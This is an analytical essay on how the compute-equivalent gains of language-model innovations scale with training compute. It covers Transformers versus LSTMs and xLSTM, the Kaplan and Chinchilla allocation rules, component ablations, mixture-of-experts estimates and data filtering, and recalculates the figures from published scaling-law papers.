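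Together, these studies suggest that small changes within one type of network barely change the slope, but that replacing the way a network combines information across tokens can change it. The modern and early Transformers fit this pattern, as do the LSTMs and recurrent highway networks at Baidu and the Transformer variants of Chen and colleagues, whose gains changed little between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP.

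### Newer recurrent networks

Recent work suggests that recurrent networks do not always scale badly. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, with a Transformer of the type used in Llama 2. They trained 672 models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP each. That range includes the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate. The xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every level of training compute.

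Part of the reason is the length of the texts. Beck and colleagues mostly used sequences of 8,192 tokens, 64 times as long as the 128 in the LSTM experiments. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token leaves out attention, which takes many operations at that length, so they counted operations exactly. The best Transformer and the best xLSTM of the same size had about the same loss, but the xLSTM took fewer operations to train, so a developer could train a larger xLSTM with the same compute. As they increased the sequence length from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best Transformer size for a fixed amount of compute shrank, while the best xLSTM size hardly changed. The gain between these two designs therefore depends on text length as well as compute.

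The researchers developed xLSTM themselves, and some work at NXAI, a company that builds on it, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The Transformer in their tests also used standard attention, with none of the newer methods that reduce the computation needed for long texts.

An xLSTM is quite different from the LSTM that Transformers replaced. Like a Transformer, it has many layers and alternates between combining tokens and processing each token separately. Its recurrent step can also process a training text in parallel. Its success is therefore little evidence of how well a classic one-layer LSTM would do with better tuning. But it does suggest that a fixed-size memory does not by itself make a network scale badly, and that some of the Transformer's gain over the LSTM may come from features that a recurrent network can share.

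The gain also depends greatly on which algorithm the Transformer is compared with. Its gain over a 2017-style LSTM at 10²² FLOP is, by extrapolation, in the hundreds or thousands. On long texts, its gain over an xLSTM is below 1, meaning the Transformer needs more compute to reach the same loss.

Training classic LSTMs on a larger budget, with depth and learning rate tuned at each size, would test the extrapolation directly. Even 10²⁰ FLOP would be informative, because the fitted exponents predict a gain of about 94 if the LSTM's budget is fixed at that level and 540 if the Transformer's is, while equal exponents would leave the gain at about 7 in both cases.

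## Dividing training compute between parameters and data: the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

Gundlach and colleagues found strongly scale-dependent gains from two changes. One was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and the other changed only how developers divided training compute between the size of the model and the amount of text. A training run takes about C = 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a compute budget fixes the product of N and D. With 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, a developer can train a billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, 10 billion on 200 billion, or 100 billion on 20 billion. A model that is too small can't capture the patterns in so much text, and one that is too large is trained on too little text to learn them, so the loss is lowest at a size in between.

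### The two rules

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) gave the first influential rule for dividing training compute between parameters and data. The team trained Transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, for a compute budget C, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on about 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

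Developers did build bigger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and the largest ordinary Transformer two years later had 530 billion. Developers trained both on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best size for a given amount of compute, C, in three ways. First, they trained each size for several different lengths and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss, which gave an exponent of 0.49. Third, they fitted one formula for the loss to all the runs, which gave 0.46. They concluded that parameters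 and data should grow in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

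### Deriving the gain

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They took the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues' third method as the truth:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the irreducible loss. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. Minimizing L with 6ND held at C gives the best size, N = 0.60 × C^0.452, and the lowest loss for each budget. Solving that for compute gives the cheapest way to reach a loss L:

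compute needed = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

The Kaplan rule sets the number of parameters to N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and the number of training tokens to D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27, where C is training compute in FLOP. At C = 10²² FLOP, it gives 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens. The loss formula then gives 0.10 for the parameter term and 0.44 for the data term, a reducible loss of 0.54. The best allocation reaches the same loss with 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, by training 3 billion parameters on about 165 billion tokens. The gain, measured as the ratio of the two amounts of compute, is about 3.4.

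| Budget (FLOP) | Parameters, Kaplan rule | Parameters, best by the formula | Tokens per parameter, Kaplan rule | Tokens per parameter, best | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.7 million | 10 million | 560 | 16 | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 50 million | 81 million | 67 | 26 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 640 million | 8 | 40 | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 5.2 billion | 1 | 63 | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 41 billion | 0.12 | 98 | 18 |

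The gain first shrinks and then grows because the model sizes given by the two rules cross at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where both are about 175 million parameters and the gain is exactly 1. The Kaplan rule gives a model that is too small below that budget and too large above it, by a factor that keeps growing as the budget increases.

In this formula the gain depends only on how far the chosen size is from the best one, and small errors add little compute. A model half or twice the best size needs about 16% more compute to reach the same loss. Correcting a fourfold error in size reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.8, and correcting a tenfold error reduces it by a factor of between 4 and 5. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar tolerance with their own formula, in which models 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needed only 20% more compute.

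The Transformer's gain over the LSTM came from two straight lines with different slopes on a logarithmic graph. Here only the Chinchilla rule gives a straight line, with reducible loss falling as C^−0.154, where C is training compute. Under the Kaplan rule, the reducible loss is the sum of two power laws. The parameter term falls as C^−0.248 and dominates at small budgets, so the Kaplan curve at first approaches the Chinchilla curve. The data term falls only as C^−0.076 and dominates at large budgets, so the gap then widens.

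As training compute C becomes very large, only the data term matters, and the gain grows as C^0.508. Gundlach and colleagues suggest using this power law from roughly 10²³ FLOP, but that is too early, because at that budget the power law gives a gain of 3.0 while the full formula gives 7.3.

The left side of the curve is weak evidence. The gain of 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP comes from extrapolating the loss formula to a model of 1.7 million parameters, while the smallest DeepMind model had 70 million. Hoffmann and colleagues also note that their formula fits runs below 10²¹ FLOP less well than larger ones.

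### Why the Kaplan rule was wrong

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated Kaplan and colleagues' experiment and corrected its faults one at a time. They analyzed more than 900 runs on two collections of web text, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent with which the best model size grows with training compute after each correction.

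| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their compute estimates, which understated compute by about 10% for large models and about 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore seemed to use compute more efficiently than they did, so the best model size appeared to start lower at small compute budgets and grow faster as budgets increased.

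Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises gradually. It lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, which was about as much text as the small models should have used in their whole run. These models needed extra text to get through the warm-up, and this inflated the best amount of data at small compute budgets. Because it started too high, the best amount rose slowly as budgets grew, so data seemed to matter less and less.

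The third fault was the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its parameters. With a fixed batch of about half a million tokens, the best small models got only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues knew about this and corrected for it with a formula, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size but put the other two faults back, they got an exponent of 0.72.

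Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the difference between the two rules on the learning-rate schedule, because Kaplan and colleagues had set their schedule for runs much longer than the best ones. Porian and colleagues found that the schedule affects the loss but hardly changes the exponent. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also blame the uncounted parameters and the small models, along with Kaplan and colleagues' use of a power law without an irreducible loss term.

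All three faults matter less as models grow. The output layer becomes a tiny share of the compute, a fixed warm-up becomes short compared with the run, and large models are less sensitive to the batch size. Correcting either of the last two faults lowers the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest compute budgets and by very little at the largest. The gain from a better allocation, by contrast, grows with scale.

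Because the faults distorted only the small end of the range, they changed the slope of the fitted line. Porian and colleagues' main runs, which roughly match the budgets of the 2020 experiments, stop at 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Between 10¹⁸ FLOP and that point, the Kaplan rule wastes less than a tenth of the compute according to the loss formula, so nobody would have noticed the problem from the loss alone. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times more, and over that range the error in the exponent grows into a more than tenfold error in model size.

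### How large the gain was in practice

The derivation assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule exactly, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which recipe many developers used. Porian and colleagues say the rule influenced the sizes of GPT-3 and several later models. But according to the same loss formula, these models' actual sizes were much closer to optimal than the sizes the rule would have given.

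| Model | Actual parameters | Actual tokens | Parameters by the Kaplan rule | Gain over the Kaplan rule | Gain over the actual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 510 billion | 11 | 3.0 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 720 billion | 13 | 3.9 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 | 6.3 |

The rule as Gundlach and colleagues wrote it may also be too extreme. Kaplan and colleagues' rule uses the compute a run would need with very small batches, and they estimated that a run at an efficient batch size takes twice as much. Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have allowed for this. Their Kaplan size for 10²¹ FLOP is 4.68 billion parameters, which is what the rule gives for half that budget, while Gundlach and colleagues' version gives 7.7 billion. (In a direct test at 10²¹ FLOP, a model of 2.80 billion parameters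 reached a lower loss than one of 4.74 billion.) Halving the budget reduces the gain from 3.4 to 2.1 at 10²² FLOP and from 18 to 8.7 at 10²⁴.

The gain is larger if the budget is fixed for the Chinchilla rule instead of the Kaplan rule. The published gain at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is 3.7, meaning that the Chinchilla rule needs 3.7 times less compute to match a model trained with that budget under the Kaplan rule. If the Chinchilla rule gets that budget instead, the Kaplan rule needs about 7.1 times as much compute to match it.

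The loss formula is also uncertain. It came from the third of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, which disagreed somewhat with the other two. At Gopher's budget, the first method puts the best model size at 67 billion parameters and the third at 40 billion. The rounded constants that Gundlach and colleagues used give about 32 billion. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues partially reconstructed the DeepMind data and refitted the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports their finding that fixing problems in the fitting procedure and not rounding the constants brought the third method into line with the others. With these corrections, the best model is larger at high budgets, so the Kaplan rule is less far off and the gain of 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP is probably too high.

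The rule of growing parameters and data in about the same proportion has held up better than the constants. The 2025 study concludes that the rule is robust, and the exponents in Porian and colleagues' corrected experiments are close to 0.5. The exponent varies somewhat with the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.53 for computer code, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek found 0.58 on OpenWebText2, though Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of that text.

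### Training past the optimum

Both rules minimize the loss for a given amount of training compute, without counting the cost of running the model afterward. Kaplan and colleagues noted that a smaller model makes sense when that cost matters. In 2024, Porian and colleagues wrote that it was increasingly common to train medium-sized models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and gave Meta's Llama models and Mistral 7B as examples. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes this approach as a way to get the best performance within a limit on running costs. Many leading developers no longer publish the parameter and token counts of their models, so it is hard to tell how far those models depart from the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter.

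According to the loss formula, a model a quarter of the best size for its training budget takes roughly 1.8 times as much training compute as the best allocation would need to reach the same loss. But the best allocation would produce a model about three times as large, which would take about three times as much compute to run. The smaller model therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of only 0.55 over the Chinchilla rule, although it may well need less compute overall if it is widely used.

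## Other changes to language models: gains that stay constant, grow or shrink with scale

Besides adopting the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, developers have made many smaller changes to language models since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues measured several of them and found that their gains hardly depend on scale. Mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, seems to gain more as compute grows, but estimates of its gain range from 2-fold to more than 40-fold. Filtering the training text helps small training runs but can harm very large ones.

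### Replacing one component at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers take a finished model, swap one component for an older one and measure how much more compute the model needs. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared them all at a total loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

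| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each step | Normalization after each step | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Any common learning-rate schedule | Another common schedule | under 1.05 |

Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a steady range, and RMSNorm does this more simply than LayerNorm. An activation function is a fixed curve that the network applies to its internal numbers. Position encoding gives the network each token's place in the text, because attention alone does not account for word order. The sinusoidal version adds a wave pattern to each token's numbers, while the rotary version rotates them so that attention scores depend on the distance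 between two tokens.

The gain from rotary embeddings probably depends on text length, and these experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite other estimates of the gain, ranging from 1.1 to 1.7.

The optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into parameter updates. SGD applies one learning rate to every parameter, while AdamW adapts the size of the update for each one. Gundlach and colleagues also trained Transformers of many sizes with SGD, and the loss fell with compute at nearly the same slope as with AdamW. This suggests that AdamW's gain stays constant with scale. But SGD was less stable, and they found it nearly impossible to scale with batch sizes above 128. Large training runs usually need large batches to keep many processors busy, so the gap could be wider in practice than the 1.67 they measured with a batch size of 64. Their study covers innovations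 only up to 2023, so it leaves out newer optimizers such as Muon.

The optimizer is the only component whose gain they measured at several sizes. The early Transformer, which has older choices for activation, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule, has nearly the same scaling exponent as the modern one (0.089 against 0.093), and they infer that no single component changes the slope much. That is likely but not certain, because one component's gain could grow while another's shrinks, and the two could cancel out. If both exponents are exact, the small difference between them doubles the modern Transformer's gain over the early one between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP, while its gain over the LSTM grows about 90-fold.

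### Why separate gains do not multiply

If two changes act independently, their gains multiply, so one that saves a factor of 2 and another that saves a factor of 3 together save a factor of 6. Gundlach and colleagues measured smaller combined gains than multiplying predicts. They found a gain of 1.33 from the four components that separate the early Transformer from the modern one, compared with a predicted 3.55. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, they measured 7.9, compared with a predicted 21.7.

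They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Components of a neural network can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose two components work only as a pair, and the pair halves the compute. Removing either one, or both, then doubles the compute. Multiplying the two ablation results gives a gain of 4, although the true gain is 2. Adding either component alone to the old model would give no gain.

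The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The gain of 1.33 comes from comparing two fitted scaling laws, while the individual training curves give a gain of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence, because its prediction is the same 3.55 multiplied by a gain of about 6 for the step from the LSTM to the early Transformer. On the individual curves, the same calculation predicts a gain of about 7.8 for the whole step, and the measured gain is 5.9. The combined gain is still smaller than the product of the separate gains, but by about a quarter instead of nearly two thirds.

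### Sorting changes by their dependence on compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models could keep improving if governments restricted access to advanced chips. They call a change compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it gives large gains at high compute but little or no benefit, or harm, at low compute. They have no category for gains that shrink as compute grows.

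They first sorted seven well-known changes into compute-dependent and compute-independent groups, using published results and reasoning about how each one works. The compute-dependent group has the Transformer (a gain of 20 to 50), mixture-of-experts (7 to 11), sparse attention (4.8 to 7) and multi-query attention (about 1). Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention saves memory by letting parts of the attention step share data, which mainly makes the finished model faster and barely changes training efficiency. The compute-independent group has rotary encoding (1.7), LayerNorm (1.67) and FlashAttention, which speeds up training two- to fourfold by rearranging the attention calculation to suit a GPU's memory, without reducing the number of operations.

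Most of these figures each come from a single comparison. The figure for rotary encoding, 1.7, is the ratio of the sizes of two models, with 110 million and 65 million parameters, that performed about equally well after the same number of training steps. One ratio isn't enough to tell whether the gain depends on scale.

Their own experiments did use two sizes, small GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each for 50,000 steps, then divided 50,000 by the number of steps a modified model needed to reach the unmodified model's final loss. If a modified model never reached that loss, they used its best loss as the target.

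| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the experiments support their framework. The changes they call compute-independent helped at both sizes, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, the three changes would do harm at about 240 million parameters, yet developers use one of them, rotary encoding, in much larger models. More likely, two sizes and unfinished training runs (a full run takes about 600,000 steps) are too little evidence to establish a trend. The compute-dependent changes never reached a gain above 1. They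 did less harm at the larger size but did not bring the large benefits that the definition requires.

The results for the larger model also contain an inconsistency. Multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should mean a gain above 1 under the stated method, but the published gains are 0.93 and 0.96.

In these experiments, the gains did nearly multiply. Multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, and the measured combined gains were 3.48 and 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues added components to an old model, while Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a new one. The two groups also tested different components, so both results can be right.

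### Mixture-of-experts: a gain between 2 and 40

After the attention step in each layer of a standard Transformer, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. These networks hold most of the model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each one with several networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few experts for each token. Ling-mini-beta, a test model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion, its active parameters, for each token. Because training compute depends mainly on the active parameters, the model can have far more parameters than an ordinary, or dense, model trained with the same compute.

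Researchers calculate the compute-equivalent gain from separate scaling laws for dense and mixture models. Three estimates differ widely:

- Gundlach and colleagues use a constant gain of 2. They did not test mixtures themselves and chose this figure as a cautious ceiling after reviewing earlier comparisons, one of which involved image models. They gave less weight to a study with larger gains because it did not compare models at equal compute.
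- Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at Ant Group and predict a gain of over 7 at 10²² FLOP.
- Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, report a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and over 40 beyond 10²⁵.

Forethought cites the two larger estimates as evidence that the gain is above 2 and grows with scale. Both papers report a growing gain and publish the formulas behind it, so the gains can be recalculated at the same budgets.

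| Compute used to train the mixture (FLOP) | Gain by Krajewski and colleagues' formula | Gain by Tian and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 16 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 19 | 4.9 |
| 6.5 × 10²¹ | 21 | 6.9 |
| 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 26 | 14 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 28 | 17 |

The middle column is calculated from the losses that Krajewski and colleagues predict for their mixtures and their rounded formula for dense models. It gives 28 instead of over 40 at the largest budget, and rounding could explain most of the difference. The right-hand column is for the design that Tian and colleagues used for their prediction, in which each token uses 3.1% of the experts. The column uses base-10 logarithms of compute and base-2 logarithms of expert size, which reproduces their published figure. Tian and colleagues count only the operations that produce a prediction, about a third of the usual total, so their gains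 would be about a tenth lower by the usual count.

The gain grows slowly in both cases. Ten times the compute multiplies it by about 1.26 according to Tian and colleagues, and by less than 1.1 according to the recalculated figures for Krajewski and colleagues. By comparison, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 when the Transformer's budget rises tenfold.

#### Why the estimates disagree

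Much of the disagreement between the estimates of 2 and 7 comes from the design of the mixture. Tian and colleagues found that the gain rises as the share of experts in use falls, down to the lowest share they tested, 0.8%. The gain also depends on the size of the experts. Older designs typically used experts as large as the feed-forward network they replaced, while newer designs use many smaller experts, which lets the router match experts to tokens more precisely. For a mixture that uses one expert in eight, with the largest experts they tested, their formula gives a gain of only 2.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Full-size experts would be four times as large as those and should gain less. A ceiling of 2 is therefore reasonable for many older mixtures but too low for recent ones. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may bring gains that depend on scale.

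The two larger estimates differ even for similar designs. In Krajewski and colleagues' models, each expert layer has 64 times as many parameters as it uses for one token. For a mixture like that, with the smallest experts in their main experiments, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 5.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP, not 20.

Part of the difference may come from the effect of expert size. Krajewski and colleagues found that smaller experts generally lowered the loss for a given number of training steps. Performance declined when the experts were extremely small, but they left this out of their formula, in which smaller is always better. Tian and colleagues found that the loss starts to rise again at a less extreme size. They define expert size differently, and in their units the main experiments of Krajewski and colleagues stop just before the best size. For large budgets, Krajewski and colleagues'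 formula favors even smaller experts, which would waste compute according to Tian and colleagues' results. The dense models used for comparison may also contribute to the difference. By Krajewski and colleagues' formula, lowering a dense model's reducible loss by only 8% takes almost four times the compute, so small differences in how well each team tuned its dense models could cause large differences in the gain.

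Neither formula has much direct support at the largest budgets. Krajewski and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 billion to 130 billion tokens. Only about one parameter in 43 was active, so their largest run used at most about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They also fitted an irreducible loss of 0.47, far below the 1.68 to 2.01 that other researchers have estimated for web text. Their formula predicts a total loss of 1.37 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which no model could reach if the higher estimates also apply to their data, so the figure of over 40 is the least reliable of the three.

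Tian and colleagues ran experiments up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and tested their prediction at a larger scale by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta reached a slightly lower loss with roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a seventh of the dense model's compute. This is the best evidence for a large gain at a realistic scale, although it comes from one pair of models built by the company that proposed the formula.

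An earlier study by Aidan Clark and others found the opposite trend, with dense models overtaking mixtures at very large sizes. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to the study's fixed data set of 130 billion tokens, which left the largest models badly undertrained. When they adjusted the amount of text to the training budget, they found that mixtures were more efficient at every scale. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) shows that, of five earlier scaling laws, only Krajewski and colleagues' included expert size, and that Clark's left out the amount of data. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) points out that in some cases adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law, not its exponents, so the gain there would be nearly the same at every scale.

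All these gains are measured in operations, so they leave out the memory needed to store inactive experts and the time needed to move data between processors. In one of Krajewski and colleagues' tests, halving the expert size again lowered the loss for a given number of training steps but not for a given number of hours, because the router had more experts to choose from, which made each step slower.

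### Data filtering: a gain that shrinks

Developers usually filter web text before training on it, to remove spam, repetition and other text that seems of little use. Filtering can be very effective at moderate scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claim that DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered collection, gives a tenfold efficiency gain, although they put most older web collections within a factor of 3 of one another. But filtering leaves less text to train on, and a large enough model may learn something from the discarded text.

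Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Pages with enough common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Pages without too much repetition | 45.3% |
| English pages | 28.2% |
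| RefinedWeb (the three filters above and similar ones) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb without duplicates and low-quality pages) | 2.1% |

They trained models of different sizes on each version, from less than one pass over the text to many passes. They measured the average loss on three cleaner collections of text, so the unfiltered sample had no built-in advantage.

At low compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. Even after 100 billion tokens of training, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on four of the five filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. From 330 million parameters upward, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions if training lasted long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. The compute-equivalent gain from filtering therefore falls from above 1 to below 1 as compute grows. The gain is undefined once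 training on the filtered text can no longer bring the loss down to the level reached with the unfiltered text.

The crossover also depends on how much text there is. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples, using RefinedWeb as the only filter. These are the approximate points at which a model with a billion parameters does better on the unfiltered text:

| Size of the unfiltered sample | Passes over the sample | Training compute at the crossover (FLOP) |
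|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 6 × 10²⁰ |

A sample 15 times as large makes the crossover about 150 times as high. With plenty of text, a developer can train on good pages for a long time before running out of new ones, so discarding the rest does little harm. For a model with 80 million parameters, the crossover disappeared at 10 billion tokens.

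Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these results to a full collection of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text would become the better choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times their estimate of the compute used for the largest current models. They reached nearly the same figure under two assumptions. The first was 600 training tokens per parameter, which at 10³⁰ FLOP implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the text. The second was four passes, which implies about 170 trillion parameters. Their agreement adds only limited support, because both calculations extend the same crossover data by many orders of magnitude.

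#### Looser filters for larger budgets

Developers can vary how strictly they filter pretraining data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) looked for the share of pages that gave the best benchmark accuracy at each compute budget. In a collection already filtered to the RefinedWeb standard, the best share grew as compute to the power 0.14 and reached the top 10% of pages at 10²³ FLOP. In Nemotron-CC, it grew as compute to the power 0.25 and reached 30% at the same budget.

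If these trends continued, the best share would reach 100% at about 10³⁰ FLOP for the RefinedWeb collection and 10²⁵ for Nemotron-CC. The first figure matches Mohri and colleagues' estimate, but probably by coincidence, because their pool included all the pages that RefinedWeb leaves out. The gap between the two figures shows how much the crossover depends on the text. Because the best share rises with scale, a filter chosen anew at each scale gradually loses its advantage, while a strict filter kept at every scale eventually does harm.

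A similar reversal occurs with images. According to *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), models trained on captioned images did better with a filter that kept about 10% of the data, but only up to 450 million training iterations. By then, the models had seen each example the filter kept about 32 times. The reversal might come much later with a larger pool of data, as it did in the text experiments.

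Mohri and colleagues also added pages with their words in random order to their smallest sample. The shuffled pages made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but they improved the 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens of training, unless there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text. Shuffled pages still show which words tend to appear together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can learn from bad text without letting it interfere with what it learns from good text, while a small model lacks the capacity to keep them apart. False statements that look like reliable ones would still do harm. In a brief check of Common Crawl pages on four exam subjects, the researchers found at least ten times as many pages supporting the correct answers as contradicting them.

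Their experiments used only dense models and left out the later training stages that turn a language model into a usable assistant. They warn that mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive to poor data. They estimate that filtering is still worthwhile at today's budgets.

### Speed-run contests and reinforcement learning

In contests such as the nanoGPT speedrun, entrants try to train a small model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. A record measures a gain at one scale, and part of that gain can come from software changes that leave the training method the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions a 9% speed-up from installing a newer version of the PyTorch library.

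Nanochat, a recent project also discussed in the essay, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 in training costs. GPT-2 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. A rough guess in the essay is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better training methods 5, software optimization 2.5 and better data 8. Data is the largest of these factors, but the filtering experiments give reason to doubt that the part of the data gain due to filtering would persist at a much larger scale.

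Since about 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. This form of reinforcement learning has probably brought some of the largest recent improvements, but no one has published a clean function relating its gain to training compute. Forethought explains why one would be hard to obtain. Rewards can teach a model only if it already solves some of the problems, so the method may barely work on small models, which suggests that its gain grows with scale. But reinforcement learning comes at the end of a long series of training stages, each of which affects the result. Its main benefit is probably better performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems, for which there is no agreed measure comparable to the loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase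 in pretraining compute, but that is a single multiplier, and these models also cost much more to run.

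## Yearly rates of algorithmic progress in AI, and what they are measured against

Researchers often combine all these changes, from the Transformer to better data filters, into one yearly rate, the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. Anson Ho collected the published estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI. Including their margins of error, the estimates range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. They vary partly because data is scarce and partly because researchers hold different things fixed, such as a level of performance, a training budget or an older method.

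### Reaching an old result with less compute

Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold. In a similar comparison for translation, a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute. The factor of 44 is the reduction in compute for someone who wanted a 2012-quality classifier in 2019. It does not measure how much compute AlexNet's design would have needed to match the best classifiers of 2019, if it could have matched them at all.

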